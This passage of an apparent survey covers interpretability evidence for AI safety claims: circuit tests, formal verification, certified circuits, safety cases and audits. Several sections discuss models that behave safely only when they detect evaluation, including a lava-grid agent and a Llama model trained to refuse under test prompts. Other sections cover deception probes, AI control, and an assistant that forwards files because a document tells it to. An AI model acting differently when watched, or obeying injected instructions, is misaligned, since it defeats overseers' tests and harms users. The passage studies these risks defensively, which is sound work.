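Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit and that Pythia models use a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. If this pattern holds more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one. Two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva could not explain with certainty.

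The method still relies on a circuit to identify which components can change without affecting the behaviour. If many circuits pass, choosing a different one could produce different variants and perhaps different scores. The similarity measure is linear, so the assumption behind linear maps applies here too.

### Stating the assumptions

Every test in this area depends on conditions that its score does not measure. In network J, a perfect IIA would support the partial-sum account only if the swap had not activated an otherwise unused pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call such conditions identification assumptions, a term from econometrics, and argue that any paper making a causal claim should state them.

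To find out how often this happens, they audited papers on circuits, patching, probing, causal abstraction and sparse autoencoders, which, like transcoders, break activations down into features. The main audit covered ten papers, and an extension covered 30. None of the 30 had a section on identification assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of them, depending on the coding rule, used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions this required.

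The figure of none out of 30 is limited evidence because the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which cannot show whether the main text has such a section. They also often disagreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The main audit examined the main texts of ten papers and also found no dedicated section, though six papers discussed assumptions in part. A single coder carried out this audit, and Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so it does not show how common the practice is. Still, both audits suggest that authors rarely list their assumptions where readers can easily find them.

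Lin and Liu also give an example of why disclosure matters. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders often assume that the features they find are the model's own basic units. But in a 2025 study, Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. If earlier papers had stated the assumption, readers would have known which conclusions this result affected.

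Their proposal has five steps:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
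5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions were false.

For the indirect-object circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate a parallel one, and that the logit difference measures the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues searched for missing heads, they found large failures of completeness, which bears on the first assumption. Lin and Liu accept that authors could fill such sections with standard phrases, and ask reviewers to check that the assumptions and tests have real content.

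### Controls

A researcher who has found a good match can check it as follows:

- **Map:** Choose the class of maps before the test, and report the scores for single units, linear maps and non-linear maps side by side.
- **Random network:** Train the same kind of map on the same architecture with random weights. The trained network should score clearly higher.
- **New inputs:** Hold out whole names, topics or sentence patterns when training the map.
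- **Wrong algorithm:** Test an algorithm that the network is unlikely to use, with the same number of variables and the same kind of map. It should score lower.
- **Whole space:** If swapping one direction changes the output, also swap the whole space around it. If that has no effect, suspect a dormant pathway.
- **Unusual activations:** Record the range of each unit in ordinary runs, and check whether the swaps take any unit outside it.
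- **Left-out parts:** Disturb the units that the explanation treats as irrelevant, separately as well as together.
- **Rivals:** Search again from different starting points, report how many explanations pass, and look for an intervention on which they disagree.
- **Assumptions:** List those that none of these checks has tested, and say which conclusions depend on them.

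## Proving agreement for every input

An explanation that passes every test may still fail on an untested input. A proof covers every input in a stated set, even if the set is infinite.

For network A, the proof takes one line. The network's output is h + c, so setting h to any number v gives v + c. This holds for 0.37 as well as for 0, 1 and 2, the only values in the earlier tests. The proof uses the weights and doesn't require running the network.

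For larger networks, such arguments become too long to write by hand, so researchers use programs called verifiers. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of unwanted outputs, and searches the set for an input that produces such an output. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

### Merging units that always agree

One way to make a proof easier is to replace the network with a smaller one that gives the same outputs. Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, applies bisimulation to the units of a network instead of the states of a system. The method divides each layer into groups. Two units may share a group only if they have:

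- the same activation function, such as max(0, x)
- the same bias, a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum
- the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer.

Two units with identical incoming weights and identical biases have equal activations on every input. If this shared activation is r and their outgoing weights to a later unit are 3 and 4, the later unit receives 3r + 4r = 7r from them. A single unit with an outgoing weight of 7 can replace both.

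One merge can lead to another. Suppose one unit in the next layer has weights of 1 and 3 from the original pair, and another has weights of 2 and 2. Both receive 4r from the pair, so these two units can merge too if their biases and other incoming weights match. Prabhakar proves that the reduced network gives the same output as the original for every input, and provides an algorithm that finds the smallest network this definition allows.

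The definition can exclude possible merges because it depends only on the weights. If one unit computes max(0, x) and another computes max(0, 2x), the second activation is always twice the first, so one unit could replace both. But their incoming weights differ, so they cannot share a group. In many networks, few units meet the conditions exactly.

### Why approximate matches loosen with depth

Prabhakar therefore also defines an approximate version, in which biases and total incoming weights may differ by up to δ within a group. Suppose the biases of the first two units differ by 0.01, and the merged unit keeps the bias of the unit whose outgoing weight is 3. The function max(0, x) never enlarges a difference, so the other unit's activation is off by at most 0.01. Multiplied by that unit's outgoing weight of 4, this becomes an error of up to 0.04. If each of ten later layers can double the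 error, the final error can reach 0.04 × 2¹⁰, or about 41.

The general bound follows the same pattern. Each layer multiplies the existing error by at most a and adds at most b. For functions such as max(0, x), a is the number of units in the largest layer times the largest weight, and b is proportional to δ. The proof also doubles the error between layers, because units in one group may deviate in opposite directions. After k layers,

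error ≤ b × ((2a)ᵏ − 1) / (2a − 1)

The published theorem has 2/a in the numerator instead of 2a, but the steps of its proof lead to 2a. With 100 units per layer and no weight above 0.1, a is 10, and ten layers give a bound of about 5 × 10¹¹ times b.

The real error is usually far smaller than the bound, which assumes that all the errors in a layer have the maximum size and push in the same direction. But a proof has to allow for this worst case unless it can show that the errors cancel. A close match at every layer may therefore prove almost nothing about the output of a deep network.

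### Smaller networks that overestimate

To prove that a network's output never exceeds a limit, it is enough to prove this for a smaller network that never gives a lower output than the original on the same input, even if the two outputs are not close. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) construct such over-approximations in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and three hidden units that apply max(0, x):

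| Unit | Weight from x₁ | Weight from x₂ | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| q | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| r | 2 | −3 | 2 |

Raising any of the three activations raises the output. For each input, a merged unit's incoming weight is the largest of the original units' weights, and its outgoing weight is the sum of their outgoing weights. Merging all three gives incoming weights of 4 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 9. The inputs are never negative, so the merged unit's activation is at least as high as that of each unit it replaces.

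The aim is to prove that the output never exceeds 32. The merged network gives 9 × 4 = 36 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, so the verifier reports a violation. On the same input, the original gives 3 × 1 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 23, so this is a false alarm.

Refinement takes a unit back out of the merger. Elboher and colleagues choose the unit whose incoming weights and activation the merger has changed most. Here that unit is p, whose weight from x₁ and activation both went from 1 to 4. With p separate, the merged network's highest output is 3 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 27. This proves the limit for the original network, which has three hidden units, by checking a network with only two.

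The method first splits units with mixed effects into as many as four copies, so that increasing any one copy can only raise or only lower the output. If increasing a unit lowers the output, the merged unit takes the smaller incoming weights instead of the larger ones. Each refinement brings the small network's output closer to the original's without letting it fall below, so the process always ends, though the final network may be no smaller than the original.

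Elboher and colleagues tested this method on 45 networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 310 units, 300 of them hidden and the rest inputs and outputs. One property they checked was that the networks always output "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far away. When the method reached an answer within the time limit, the final network had 268.8 units on average, only 13% fewer than the original. But the difficulty of verification can grow exponentially with network size, and in most cases the verifier ran significantly faster with the method than without it.

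Later work varies the approach. *DeepAbstract* (2020) merges units that behave similarly on some inputs, then transfers verification results from the merged network to the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) combines abstraction with a verifier that also outputs a proof for another program to check.

An overestimate gives only an upper limit. In *Abstraction in Neural Networks*, Lynch (2024) uses two abstract networks to describe a brain-like network whose neurons and connections can fail. One guarantees that neurons will fire, and the other, which has lower firing thresholds, guarantees that they will not.

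### Compact proofs

The merged unit in the last example doesn't have to represent anything, so such a proof doesn't require an explanation of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined whether an explanation can make a proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP layers. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

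They found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Its attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from a model's weights, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Where the explanation does not determine a value, the program assumes the worst one. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions, including these:

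| What the program does | Operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Checks only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also assumes the worst about numbers well below the largest | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Does the same without tracking a shared variable | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second program is about four million times shorter than the first. It relies on the fact that these models are right on a full sequence if they are right on every related sequence made up of the largest number, the last number and one other. The third program uses the finding that small numbers receive little attention, so it does not check them one by one.

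The last row shows how much looser a bound can become when a program considers parts of the model separately. Suppose one part contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. But the worst case is 0 for the first part and −10 for the second, so a program that adds the two worst cases can guarantee only that the total is at least −10. If the researcher knows that both parts depend on y, she can have the program combine these terms before it looks for the worst case, which gives a bound of 0.

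A tight bound is evidence of understanding only when its proof is short, because running the network on every input gives a perfect bound without explaining anything. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations on accuracy and simplicity. It also cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Many of their shorter proofs approximate the head's attention by its single strongest pattern. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for models that fit this approximation better. In the clearest case, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

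The main obstacle was error without a known structure. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several weight matrices, and approximating their product worked well. Approximating each matrix separately introduced only small errors, but their worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound trivial. This is the same problem as an error of 0.04 growing to 41. Gross and colleagues suspect that such errors often stay small in practice for reasons that have no short explanation. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with arguments about typical cases.

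### Circuits with certificates

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to search for circuits. They place the full network and a candidate circuit side by side, feed both the same input, and treat the pair as one network. The verifier then checks whether their outputs can differ by more than a tolerance δ. The requirement is

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region

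where f_C(z) is the circuit's output and f_G(z) the full network's. The search starts with the full network and tries removing one part at a time. It removes a part only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still meets the requirement.

The experiments used four image networks. Each circuit had to match its network on three test images and on every version of them made by changing each pixel by up to a small amount. Activations outside the circuit stayed at zero. A comparison search checked only the three images themselves. In the table, a part is a single unit for the digits and a filter, which detects a pattern across the image, for the others.

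| Task | Parts | Pixel change | Tolerance δ | Ordinary circuits that held throughout the region | Average parts, ordinary and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 0.01 | 2 | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 0.015 | 2 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.001 | 5 | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 |

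All the certified circuits held throughout their regions, as the search guarantees. They needed only a few more parts than the ordinary circuits, but took between 3 and 50 minutes to find on average, compared with less than a second for the ordinary ones. The comparison understates how well sampling can work, since a sampling search that also tried some altered images would probably have rejected many of the circuits that failed.

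The certificates also guarantee less than "every input" may suggest. For the digits, objects and traffic signs, the requirement covers only the logit of the correct class, so a certified circuit could still give another class a higher logit. In one stricter test on the digit network, Hadad and colleagues required every logit to stay within 4 of the original, and certified circuits averaged 28.1 of the 34 parts. Enlarging the region to a pixel change of 0.05 under the original requirement had a similar effect, with an average of 28.8 parts, so the circuit was nearly the whole network.

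Hadad and colleagues can also certify a circuit when the activations outside it are replaced with any set of values they take together on a single input in the region. Of the digit circuits found using zeros as replacements, 58.0% passed this test, as did 55.7% of those found using means.

This certificate would still miss the XOR leak described earlier, where y = m OR (a XOR b), if the circuit contained only m and y. On every ordinary input, a equals b, so no permitted replacement makes them differ. The certificate would be correct but would not cover an edit to a alone.

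### When a certified circuit is minimal

A certified circuit may contain unnecessary parts. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards of minimality and illustrate them with a small network that has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six parts, v₁ to v₆. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1. v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. Because v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output always equals x₂.

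| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any combination of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The paper illustrates the weakest standard with v₁ to v₅, but removing any one of them breaks the circuit, so the example is also locally minimal.

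Testing one part at a time can miss a smaller working circuit. In the circuit with v₁, v₂ and v₃, removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks it, but removing both leaves v₁, which works. A simple one-at-a-time search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding parts is safe in this sense when the certificate covers both inputs and replacement values, provided that any mixture of activations from different inputs also counts as a permitted replacement. Real networks may not meet the requirement on mixtures, and the XOR leak does not, because a and b never differ.

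Even proving agreement for every input doesn't rule out competing explanations. The circuit with v₁ reads x₂ directly, while the one with v₂ and v₄ computes x₂ from x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂. Both are subset-minimal and give the right output on all four inputs.

A certificate also identifies which parts are sufficient, but not what they compute. Hadad and colleagues cite Palumbo and colleagues (2025) for work on the logic inside learned circuits. That work draws on abstract interpretation, a program-analysis method that calculates what a program can do on whole sets of inputs at once.

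Network size remains the main limit on certified circuits. The largest network in these experiments has 72 filters, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models well.

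## Arguing from agreement to a safety claim

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know whether it will do something harmful. A mechanistic account can support an answer through an argument of this form, where X is the harmful act and S is a stated set of inputs:

1. According to the account, the network never does X on any input in S.
2. The network agrees with the account on the stated observables for every input in S.
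3. Therefore the network does not do X on any input in S.

Suppose an office assistant can email files to outsiders, and X is the behaviour of sending a file nobody asked it to send. Researchers find an internal variable r that seems to record whether the user has requested an email. According to their account, the assistant sends a file only if r is 1, and r is 1 only after a request.

If the observables include whether a file is sent, and the assistant's emails match the account on every input in S, then it sends no unrequested files in S. This follows from the outputs alone, whatever the value of r. The internal variable matters because nobody can run every input in S. If r really controls sending, an untested prompt can cause an unrequested email only by wrongly setting r to 1, so the researchers can concentrate on what sets r.

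### Where the argument can fail

A "never" claim about the account is guaranteed to hold for the network only if the account is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the network can do. Even if setting r to 1 makes the assistant send a file, there may be other ways for it to produce an email.

For example, the assistant might also forward a file because a document it is reading tells it to, through components that bypass r. The researchers can look for such routes by holding r at 0 while they run many kinds of prompts and disturb the components their account leaves out. A route may be inactive in ordinary use, since some components take over only when others fail, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 Small. If an email still goes out during these tests, the account is incomplete. If none does, the researchers have evidence only about the prompts and disturbances they tried.

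The set S also needs a checkable definition. "Office tasks" could include both a two-line request and a week of work with 500 documents, and r might behave differently on the two.

### From an error rate to a number of failures

Agreement is rarely exact, so in practice the second step bounds the disagreement rate. If 3,000 tests turn up no disagreements, the bound is 0.1%, which still allows 10,000 disagreements a day for a system that handles ten million queries a day.

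Not every disagreement is harmful. If one in 100 were an unrequested email, the limit would be 100 emails a day. But the researchers cannot assume this fraction, so they have to measure how often X happens. To show that X happens less than once a day on average at this volume, they would need a bound of one in ten million, which takes about 30 million tests, or three days of traffic, without a failure.

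These figures also assume that users send the same mix of inputs as the testers did. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in testing and Q(x) its probability in deployment, and suppose Q(x) is never more than w times P(x). If D is the set of inputs on which the network and the account disagree, then

Q(D) = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ w P(x) = w P(D)

where both sums run over the inputs in D. The bound therefore becomes w times 0.1%. If w is 20, it is 2%, or 200,000 disagreements a day. If w is 1,000, it is 100%, which is no limit at all.

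It is hard to establish a value for w. The researchers might know that legal questions made up 1% of their tests and 5% of real traffic, but the ratio for a particular legal question could be much higher than 5. Attackers make this worse. A jailbreak that testers would write once in a billion prompts might make up one in a thousand real prompts after somebody posts it online, a ratio of a million.

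If testing could not have produced an input, P(x) is 0 and no value of w is large enough. Suppose such inputs make up a share u of the traffic, for instance because the assistant has gained a new tool. The network might disagree with the account on all of them, so the overall bound is u + w × 0.1%. If u is 1% and w is 1, the bound allows 110,000 disagreements a day.

### After further training

A result about a network applies to the weights it had during the test. Barez and colleagues point out that when a model keeps learning after release, its evaluation describes an earlier version, and the mechanism behind a behaviour may change without affecting measured performance.

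Network A shows how this can happen. Give it direct connections from a and b to the output with weight d, and lower the weight on its hidden unit to 1 − d. Its output is

(1 − d)h + d(a + b) + c

Since h equals a + b, the output is always a + b + c, so training could move d gradually from 0 to 1 without changing any output. Setting h to 0 removes a and b from the total when d is 0, but has no effect when d reaches 1, because the network has become network G. An engineer who relied on h as an off switch would have to repeat the intervention test after every update.

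She may not know about an update. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many applications run on another company's model, which can change outside the owner's control. The application owner then cannot freeze the tested version.

### When two models pass every behavioural test

The mechanistic account would be unnecessary if output tests could establish safety without it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives conditions under which they cannot. The theorem compares two hypotheses about a model, for example that it is safe everywhere and that it is safe only in tests. It makes three assumptions:

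- **Finite testing:** The evaluator sees the model's behaviour only in a finite set of interaction histories.
- **Test awareness:** The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on a signal correlated with being in a test, such as the style of the prompts.
- **Hidden difference:** The two hypotheses predict the same behaviour throughout the tested set and different behaviour somewhere outside it.

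Under these assumptions, no test confined to that set can distinguish the hypotheses. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability. The probability of a test conversation depends on the evaluator's messages, the signals the model receives and the model's replies. The evaluator's part is the same under both hypotheses, and the replies are the same by assumption, so each possible record of the tests has the same probability under both.

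The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption of a hidden difference and does not need test awareness. Test awareness matters because it is a realistic way for such a difference to arise. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result and does not claim that behavioural tests are uninformative.

The same reasoning applies to internal recordings. If an evaluator records activations on finitely many inputs, two networks can match in every recording and still differ on other inputs. Access to the weights can allow a proof that covers every input.

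An example with a simulated agent shows how large the hidden difference can be. The agent crosses a grid that contains lava. In the evaluation layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In deployment, they appear half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Santos-Grueiro ran each agent for 100,000 episodes in each setting:

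| Agent | Failures in evaluation | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

More episodes with guardrails would not have helped. Layouts without them had zero probability in the evaluation, so no value of w applies.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output a "refuse" label when the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when it announced deployment. With the two exact prompts used in training, the model chose the right label every time on new questions. With 2,880 reworded versions, it produced the "comply" label only once, and about two-thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. A tester who varied only the wording would almost never have seen the "comply" behaviour. The experiment shows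 that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how often this happens unintentionally.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests harder to recognise. Let I be the information, in natural units, that everything the model observes gives about whether it is in a test. If tests and deployment are equally likely, the probability of any action differs between them by at most

√(2I)

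If *I* is 0.005, the difference is at most 0.1, or ten percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points requires *I* to be no more than 0.0000005. The prompts themselves count as information, so even a harmless difference between test questions and users' questions can push *I* above this limit.

### Claims that something is absent

Seth and Sankarapu apply similar reasoning to law and policy in their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while evaluators mostly provide records of its outputs.

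They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind for the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has a capability and to set limits on bias, but not to rule out deception or a hidden objective.

They also define an "audit gap", the difference between the access a law's claims seem to require and the access independent evaluators usually get. In each of the seven main examples they examined, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, the usual access was insufficient for at least one claim. This finding depends on their own reading of what each law requires, although they report that the overall result holds under other plausible readings. The gap also measures only access, so an evaluator with access to all of a model's weights would still have to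 show that no second route leads to the harmful act.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap on its own. They propose limiting the weight that legal texts give to behavioural evidence, and expanding the voluntary access that developers already give evaluators to include linear probes, activation patching and comparisons of models before and after training.

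One set of linear probes reportedly caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. At ten million responses a day, that rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms. If 1,000 of those responses were deceptive, the probes would catch at least 950 of them, but only about 1% of alarms would be correct. Such a probe could help reviewers choose what to read first, but an alarm alone would be weak evidence of deception.

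### The dispute over relying on internals

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argues for investing in this research. Amodei compares looking for deception in a model's outputs to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly on reaching it within five to ten years, and says Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

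His essay also reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On these figures, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet. Examining only some of a model's concepts can reveal a problem among them, but cannot rule out one elsewhere in the model.

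Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied a few weeks later in a personal post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He does not expect current research to produce highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. He used to believe that interpretability offered a realistic path to high reliability, because a deceptive model can easily fake its words but not its internal processes. He now thinks this argument holds behavioural methods to a standard that interpretability does not meet either. Interpretability tools introduce errors, and networks store more concepts than they have neurons, which makes the concepts hard to separate.

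The objection most relevant to safety claims is that proving a negative is difficult. A researcher who finds no deception circuit may have missed one, and Nanda asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

One commenter suggested that a researcher who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. The researcher would then not need to show that the explanation agrees with the original network, because it would replace the network. Another commenter replied that no existing explanation covered more than about 20% to 50% of even the small parts of models it addressed. According to a further reply, a reconstruction built from interpretable features can still carry unwanted information in the features' exact numerical values. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model chose the same next token as the original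 in only half of the test cases, which suggests how much performance such a substitute might lose.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest. A tool that detects most problems would meet Anthropic's goal but not Nanda's standard of reliability, which he tentatively puts at a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda also supports interpretability as one of several safeguards, partly because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. Two checks that each miss 10% of problems together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same problems. Internal and behavioural tests on the same prompts share at least one weakness, since neither covers other inputs.

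Nanda's priorities have moved towards simpler methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself a convert to probes. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), he explained that his team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering and would judge its methods on tasks connected to specific safety goals. He cited Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being evaluated, in which simple activation steering (pushing the activations in a chosen direction) worked better than more complex methods. Reducing this awareness during a test is the same kind of experiment as setting the hidden unit g to 0 in network T, which gave wrong answers only when it detected a test.

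### Mechanistic evidence in safety cases

Developers can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.

Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the assistant does not send unrequested files". The evidence might be a set of intervention tests, and the argument explains why those tests support the claim. Their framework has seven families of evidence: mechanistic, empirical, comparative, expert-driven, formal, operational and model-based.

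For the office assistant, the main claim would depend on four smaller ones: that r controls sending, that nothing else does, that the tests resemble real use, and that the weights have not changed. Intervention tests support the claim about r, but only traffic records can show whether the tests resemble real use. The main claim fails if any of the smaller claims is false, so strong evidence about r cannot compensate for poor evidence about traffic.

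Lee and colleagues also caution that large networks are not yet interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms, so arguments that depend on understanding each component do not fully apply to them. Their framework allows for mechanistic evidence, but a developer may not have enough of it.

In 2024, Anthropic published an early attempt to build a safety case around such evidence. Its three sketches concerned hypothetical models at ASL-4, a level of dangerous capability that the company had not yet fully defined. One sketch used interpretability, another used AI control (safeguards meant to work even if the model is trying to cause harm), and the third analysed the incentives that training creates. Their author, Roger Grosse, presented them as hypothetical examples, not policy. *Anthropic Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a forum post about them, quotes him acknowledging that none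 fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

In the interpretability sketch, developers would identify "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. If these features activated more than a handful of times in deployment, the developers would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one. Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, asks how anyone would find these features. Automatic labelling needs examples that activate a feature, but these features should hardly ever activate in ordinary use.

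The withdrawal rule also works only if false alarms are extremely rare. At ten million queries a day, a feature that activated by mistake once in a million queries would do so ten times daily, which could be enough to withdraw a harmless model. If the developers raised the threshold to avoid this, more genuine warnings would also occur before they acted.

Anthropic later tried the exercise on a real model, Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report with nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. The usual plan had been to argue from what a model cannot do, what it is inclined to do, and what safeguards would stop it from doing. Bowman found this division inadequate for current models, and says that working on a real deployment revealed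 constraints the hypothetical exercises had missed. This account comes from inside the company, but it suggests that much of the work is finding out how people and systems actually use the model, which cannot be learned by studying its activations.

### When a report cites the wrong evidence

Even sound internal evidence is useful in a safety case only if the people or programs reading it can tell what it supports. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested this with 60 passages from AI laws and policies. A language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, acted as the auditor. It received each passage with a package of evidence and wrote a report on what the passage required. In some conditions, the package included interpretability results showing how another model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the same passage.

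Yoo generated 600 reports under ten conditions, and human reviewers scored the 240 reports from four of those conditions. The surface package contained selected quotations and notes on the passage. The internal package contained interpretability results, and the hybrid package combined the two. A shuffled control had the same format as the internal package, but the auditor did not know that its results came from a different passage.

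The table gives the reviewers' average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, for three of these packages. Grounding is how well a report ties its claims to the passage. Misuse is how much it overinterprets evidence or relies on irrelevant internal evidence, so a lower score is better.

| Package | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
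| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Reports with the internal package contained 10.13 citations on average, compared with 3.87 for the surface package. But reports with the shuffled control contained almost as many, 9.65, so the number of citations is a poor measure of their relevance. The internal package also contained about six times as many items as the surface package, which may explain much of the increase. The misuse scores slightly exaggerate the contrast, because internal evidence can't be misused in a report that has none.

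In the shuffled condition, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The auditor could understand the passage by reading it, so it often reached the right conclusion while citing results about a different text. Checking only the conclusions would not have revealed this misuse, and only three of the 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak.

The auditor was more likely to cite evidence that was easy to read. With the internal package, it cited 93.2% of the available sparse-autoencoder entries, which had short verbal labels, but only 3.1% of the steering entries. In the shuffled control, it cited 95.9% of the sparse-autoencoder entries.

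Yoo separately used activation patching to test what affected Gemma's answers to simple questions of the same kind. For questions about whether something was obligatory, patching had an effect above the threshold at two layers, but not when Yoo changed the prompt style. For questions about who had authority, patching had no effect above the threshold at any location. The causal evidence therefore supported much less than the labels in the reports suggested.

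The experiment does not show that internal evidence is useless for auditing, because the auditor was a small language model, not a person, and could already read the text it had to interpret. An audit of hidden objectives has no such text to check against, so a shuffled control is more important there. If a safety report is just as convincing after someone swaps its internal evidence for another model's results, that evidence was not supporting the conclusion.

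### What each kind of agreement supports

The table lists the strongest conclusions that successful tests can support for several common safety claims. Each conclusion applies only to the weights that were tested.

| Claim | Observables that must agree | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely does X in testing | Whether X occurs, on independent inputs from a stated distribution | The rate of X on that distribution is below a stated bound, with stated confidence |
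| The model rarely does X in deployment | The same, plus a limit w on how much more likely any input becomes | The rate is at most w times the test bound, with no bound for inputs that testing could never sample |
| The model never does X on any input in S | Whether X occurs, with a proof that covers all of S | X does not occur in S |
| Component r controls X | Whether X occurs after researchers set r to different values | r affects X under the tested conditions, but other routes to X may exist |
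| Nothing except r leads to X | Whether X occurs with r switched off and the left-out components disturbed | The tests found no other route, and only a proof can exclude one |
| The model behaves the same outside tests | Actions with a known internal test signal switched on and off | That signal does not change the actions on the tested inputs, but others might |
| The model has no hidden objective | No agreed set of observables exists | The stated searches found no hidden objective |
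| An updated model is still safe | Everything the original claim required, measured on the new weights | The original conclusion, once the new tests support it |

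## Cases in which internal and behavioural evidence disagreed

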